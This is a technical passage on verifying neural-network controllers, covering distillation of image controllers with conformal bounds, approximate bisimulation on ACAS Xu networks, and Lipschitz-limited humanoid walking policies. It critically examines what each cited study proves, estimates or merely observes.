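| Method | Best suited to | Role of the controller's L | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid check | Two or three state variables, including random disturbances | Multiplies the mesh radius directly | Most cells fail only because of the margin K·τ |
| Bounds with second derivatives | Smooth certificates, up to about eight state variables | Multiplies part of the error on each box | The number of boxes keeps growing |
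| Bound propagation | Plants and networks made of supported operations | None | Time limit, or invalid numbers |
| Quadratic constraints | Linear plants with moderately sized networks | None, although slope limits matter | No solution, and no counterexample |

If the proof only has to cover perfect measurements, it makes sense to try bound propagation or quadratic constraints on the most accurate student first. Neither method needs a global L, so the student may pass without losing performance. Training a student with a lower Lipschitz limit for the grid check is worthwhile if the controller's term dominates K and V still decreases quickly under that limit. On the oscillator, the term 0.05·L is already small, and a sluggish controller could easily increase the total number of grid points.

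The case for lowering the limit on the Lipschitz constant L is stronger when the proof must cover measurement errors, whichever verifier one uses. Engineers can estimate the required limit before training. If the certificate tolerates a control error of size b and the sensors can be wrong by up to e, a student with L ≤ b/e is safe, provided that this limit is still high enough to stabilise the plant. Otherwise, they need better sensors or a certificate with more margin.

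## Controllers with camera images or many inputs

The proofs described so far work for controllers with a few inputs, but a controller that uses a camera has thousands. Even a small 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, and nobody has equations of motion for a pixel's brightness. One solution is to model the camera, either with an exact formula for the image at each state or with a neural network that generates images from states. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) point out that the formula takes a lot of work for each new system, and that a proof based on generated images depends on how accurate those images are. They instead distil the image controller into small student controllers that read the state directly, verify the students, and then allow for the remaining difference between the students and the image controller.

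### Verify the students, then allow for their errors

The full controllers are convolutional networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each receives an image and a velocity. The students have two layers of 20 neurons and receive the exact state. The method has five steps:

1. Record runs of the full controller and label every image with the plant's true state. This requires a simulator or a test site with extra sensors.
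2. Train one or more students to return the full controller's output for each state, with a separate student for each part of the initial set if necessary.
3. Compute reachable sets for each student's closed loop. Geng and colleagues use POLAR for this.
4. Run the full controller and the student from the same random starts, and measure how much they differ.
5. Enlarge the student's reachable sets by a bound on this difference, and check whether the last set lies inside the target.

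Training uses Fan and colleagues' two-objective updates and stops when the copying error and the Lipschitz constant are both below their thresholds, or when time runs out. If the student's own reachable sets are too loose, the program halves the Lipschitz threshold. If the student differs too much from the full controller, the program halves the error threshold and splits the region. These remedies can conflict, since a student with a lower Lipschitz constant may copy less accurately. Geng and colleagues write that a lower Lipschitz threshold almost always tightened the reachable sets, but they report no comparison with students trained without one.

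They measure the difference between the controllers in two ways. The trajectory discrepancy is the largest distance between the two controllers' trajectories at any time step, and every reachable set is widened by that distance. The action discrepancy is the largest difference between their control inputs. It widens the range of the student's output at every step, so its effects carry over to later steps. On the one-state plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), with the student u = −tanh(x) and initial states between −0.5 and 0.5, the student's state is within 0.006 of zero after three steps. A trajectory discrepancy of 0.03 raises this bound to 0.036, and an action discrepancy of 0.03 raises it to 0.043.

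Finding the largest discrepancy over all starts would require searching the space of images, so the method uses conformal prediction to estimate a bound. For each region of starts, it simulates 60 random runs and takes the 58th smallest discrepancy as the bound. A 61st random run is equally likely to have any rank among the 61, so its discrepancy is no larger than the bound with a probability of at least 58/61, or about 95%.

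### Results on three simulated plants

The pendulum had to be at an angle between 0 and 0.35 radians after 30 steps, the mountain car had to be past a given position after 60 steps, and the cart-pole had to be near its target after 20 steps. The verifier checked these conditions only at the last step. Geng and colleagues divided the initial states into 14,000 to 50,000 cells per plant and called a cell safe if ten random simulated runs from it all succeeded. The table shows the share of these safe cells that each method approved. "Sampling only" applies conformal prediction to the full controller without a student.

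| Plant | Sampling only | Trajectory discrepancy, one student | Trajectory discrepancy, several students | Action discrepancy, one student | Action discrepancy, several students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66% | 47% | 79% | 6% | 41% |
| Mountain car | 47% | 72% | 72% | 11% | 27% |
| Cart-pole | 67% | 72% | 75% | 66% | 72% |

Verification took about six hours per plant. With several students, the trajectory method approved more safe cells than sampling alone on all three plants. Between 96% and 100% of the cells the student-based methods approved were safe in simulation. This check is not very strict, because a cell where 5% of starts fail would still pass ten random runs 60% of the time.

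In another test, Geng and colleagues made the link between state and image less reliable by adding random noise to the state before the simulator drew the image. On the pendulum, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the share of safe cells that were approved from 79% to 53%. Nearly all the approved cells were still safe.

### What the 95% covers

The theorems in *Bridging Dimensions* claim more than the sampling supports. They state that, with a probability of at least 95%, the enlarged sets contain every run of the full controller from the region. But conformal prediction only gives that guarantee for the run from one new start, drawn at random. Suppose the two controllers behave identically from 97% of the starts and very differently from the other 3%. The 58th smallest of the 60 sampled discrepancies is then zero unless at least three samples fall in that 3%, which happens 27%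 of the time. The other 73% of the time, the method does not enlarge the sets at all, and they miss the runs where the controllers differ.

The claim also covers all regions at once. The pendulum has 64 regions, and if 64 independent statements each hold with 95% probability, they all hold only about 4% of the time. The figure also does not apply to a single approved cell. Each pendulum region contains 625 cells, so the 5% of starts that the bound may miss could completely fill 31 of them.

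The guarantee would be more useful if the bound were the largest of the 60 discrepancies instead of the 58th smallest. This would give 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of the starts in a region. With about 140 runs per region, the same would hold for all 64 regions together. The runs must be new, made after the last round of training, because a program that retrains until the bound looks good enough will sometimes stop on a sample whose discrepancies happen to be small.

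Covering every start would also require a limit on how fast the discrepancy can change between neighbouring starts. A Lipschitz constant for the full loop, including the camera, could give this limit, but that constant is usually unknown. The method also assumes that each state always produces the same image, so the guarantee does not cover changes in lighting or a dirty lens.

### A bound that holds for every input

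If the original network and its copy take the same inputs, a verifier can bound their difference at every input, with no sampling. This approach borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, where two systems are bisimilar if each can match everything the other does. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) defines an exact version for neural networks, which limits how much smaller the copy can be, and an approximate version that allows some difference. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, measure the difference by

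ε = the largest value of ‖original(x) − copy(x)‖ over all x in a given input set

Their formal definition takes the largest ε for which the relation holds, but it should take the smallest, because the relation also holds for every larger ε. The formula they compute with is correct.

To bound ε, they merge the two networks into one:

1. The first layer passes the same input to both networks.
2. The networks run side by side without connections between them. Extra layers in the shallower network pass its values on unchanged.
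3. A final layer subtracts the copy's output from the original's.

A verifier then computes a set that contains all outputs of the merged network, and the largest norm in this set bounds ε. If the copy's outputs avoid the unsafe set of outputs enlarged by ε, the original's outputs avoid the unsafe set.

The verifier has to preserve the relation between the two halves, the original and the copy. Let the original be |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −0.1 and 1, and let the copy keep only the neuron ReLU(x). The difference is ReLU(−x), which is at most 0.1, so ε is 0.1. Plain intervals put the original between 0 and 1.1 and the copy between 0 and 1, and subtracting them gives a bound of 1.1. If outputs of 1.15 or more are unsafe, the exact ε completes the proof because 1 + 0.1 is below 1.15. The interval bound does not, because 1 + 1.1 is 2.1.

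The method assumes that both networks have the same number of inputs and outputs, so it cannot compare an original that takes images with a copy that takes the state. It also assumes that the original has at least as many layers as the copy. The verifier must process the merged network, which contains the entire original, so the method doesn't help if the original is too large for any useful analysis.

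Xiang and Shao tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The copies had two hidden layers of 10 neurons. For 18 of 27 networks, proving one safety property for the copy also proved it for the original. The other nine results were uncertain. Three of those originals violated the property, and for the other six ε was too large, at 0.037 or more. It was at most 0.025 for the 18 successes.

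Verifying the copies first reduces Xiang and Shao's total verification time by only 19%, though they describe the saving as significant. Verifying all 27 originals took 2,238 seconds. Verifying the copies took 13 seconds but left nine cases uncertain, and checking the originals for those cases takes another 1,792 seconds. The 19% does not account for the time to train the copies and compute ε, which Xiang and Shao do not report. The saving would be larger if one ε were used for many properties on the same input set.

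Distillation can also reduce ε. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Mo and colleagues retrained a copy with corrected labels at the inputs where it differed most from the original. On one small random network, ε fell from 0.107 to 0.069. The correction, as printed, adds a positive number to the copy's output even where that output is already too high. The original network's output would be a better label, since the original can be queried.

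Neither experiment involves a closed loop. In a closed loop, a reachability verifier could add an error of up to ε to the copy's output at every step, as Geng and colleagues do with their sampled bound. The result would then hold with certainty for the given equations, provided the input set for which ε was computed contains every state the loop can reach.

### Lipschitz limits for smooth walking

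Controllers for humanoid robots also have too many inputs for a grid, and they are usually networks trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers limit the Lipschitz constant of these controllers mainly to make the robots move smoothly. In many simulators, motors can change their torque instantly, so a policy may learn to switch torques rapidly. Real motors cannot change torque that quickly, so the robot vibrates.

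A common remedy is a gradient penalty. *DAMP* (2026), a recent method for humanoid walking, adds this term to the training loss:

average over recorded states s and actions a of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability density for action a in state s. During training, the policy usually adds noise with standard deviation σ to its output. For a policy with one output, the penalty then averages to the squared slope of the output divided by σ².

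Penalizing the average squared slope at sampled states does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound. A policy with a slope of 100 in 0.1% of the recorded states and zero in the rest has about the same average squared slope as one with a slope of 3.2 everywhere. The penalty also does not apply to states the robot never visited in training.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation, which needs no extra gradients. Training used 12 GB of graphics memory instead of 19 GB. Their robot, TOCABI, is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. The policy controlled the torques of 12 leg joints. On the real robot, a policy without smoothing vibrated and failed to walk. The table compares the other policies in five-second hardware tests. Each cell shows the average change in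 torque between control steps, in newton metres, followed by the error in following the commanded speed.

| Command | Penalties in the reward | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 13.7 / 0.018 | 16.3 / 0.016 | 7.4 / 0.032 |
| Turn | 10.7 / 0.012 | 4.5 / 0.006 | 3.5 / 0.015 |
| Walk and turn | 12.3 / 0.023 | 5.7 / 0.037 | 6.0 / 0.055 |

Neither Lipschitz method produced visible vibrations. Spectral normalisation gave the smallest torque changes on two of the three commands, but its tracking error was 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the gradient penalty. As in the pendulum and Pong experiments, the limit could be too low; the best network had a limit of 0.2, and one with a limit of 0.1 failed to learn.

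Spectral normalisation can provide a real Lipschitz bound, unlike the gradient penalty, although Shin and colleagues only approximated the spectral norms. They derived a limit on the gradient of log π that should hold 95% of the time, but the derivation treats the policy as having one output instead of twelve. None of their tests used measurement errors chosen by an attacker.

### Different limits in different directions

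A robot that touches people or objects should yield when something pushes it. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, limit the stiffness of the closed loop, with a separate limit for each direction. Their policy sets a target position for each joint, and a simple motor controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring. For one joint, the effective stiffness is

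K = K_p·(1 − α·J)

where K_p is the motor controller's stiffness, α scales the policy's output, and J is the slope of that output with respect to the joint's position. With K_p = 100 and α = 0.25, a slope of 0 gives a stiffness of 100, and a slope of 2 gives 50. To yield more easily, the policy has to move the target along with the joint, which requires a larger slope. Lowering an ordinary Lipschitz limit to zero would only bring the stiffness to 100.

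Training penalises stiffness above the limit at sampled states. For one joint, the inequality as printed restricts K to the square root of the intended limit, so a limit of 100 would allow only 10. The penalty does not guarantee that the hand's stiffness stays within the limit. In simulation, with a steady load of 40 newtons on the hand of a Unitree G1 robot, the estimated stiffness was about 1,000 newtons per metre for a limit of 1,000, but about 400 for a limit of 200.

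He and Nakamura tied a 2.5-kilogram weight to the real G1's hand and dropped it. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with direction-dependent Lipschitz limits, compared with 2.4 seconds without a Lipschitz limit. When the robot stepped on foam pads, its body rotated about half as fast on average with these limits as without any. The researchers tested a policy with a single Lipschitz limit only in simulation, so the hardware results do not show that direction-dependent limits work better than a single one. In simulated walking, the direction-dependent limits reduced jitter in the policy's output but increased jitter in the joint speeds, compared with the single limit. Energy use was higher than with the single limit according to the paper's text, but slightly lower according to its table.

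If smooth motion is the only goal, limiting physical quantities directly may work better than a Lipschitz constraint. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits for the upper and lower body on quantities such as joint speed and acceleration. In simulation, the leg commands changed by 5.0 radians per second on average, compared with 8.8 for a gradient-penalty policy and 12.0 for one with little smoothing. The method's own developers made this comparison, but the result is plausible because the output can change quickly when the robot moves quickly, even under a Lipschitz limit.

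### How to state the results

A report on any of these controllers should distinguish between proven properties, estimates from samples, and test results.

| Case | Proved | Estimated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum controlled from images | A set containing every state the student's loop can reach | A bound on the difference between the student and the full controller | Nearly all approved cells passed ten simulated runs |
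| Compressed ACAS Xu networks | 18 originals meet the property for every input in the set | Nothing | Nothing about aircraft in flight |
| TOCABI with spectral normalisation | A limit on the network's slope, if an exact calculation confirms the norms | Slopes during training | Five-second walks without visible vibration |
| G1 with stiffness limits | Nothing about the trained policy | Hand stiffness in simulation | Faster settling after an impact |

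For a random pendulum start in a region, the probability that the verifier approves the start's cell but the full controller misses the target is at most 5%, averaged over the random choice of the 60 test runs. This bound applies only to the equations of motion and the simulated camera used, so a statement of the result should name both. It would be wrong to say that "the image controller is safe with 95% confidence." For the walking robots, the Lipschitz-limited policies vibrated less in the tests, but they have not been proven safe or robust to measurement errors.
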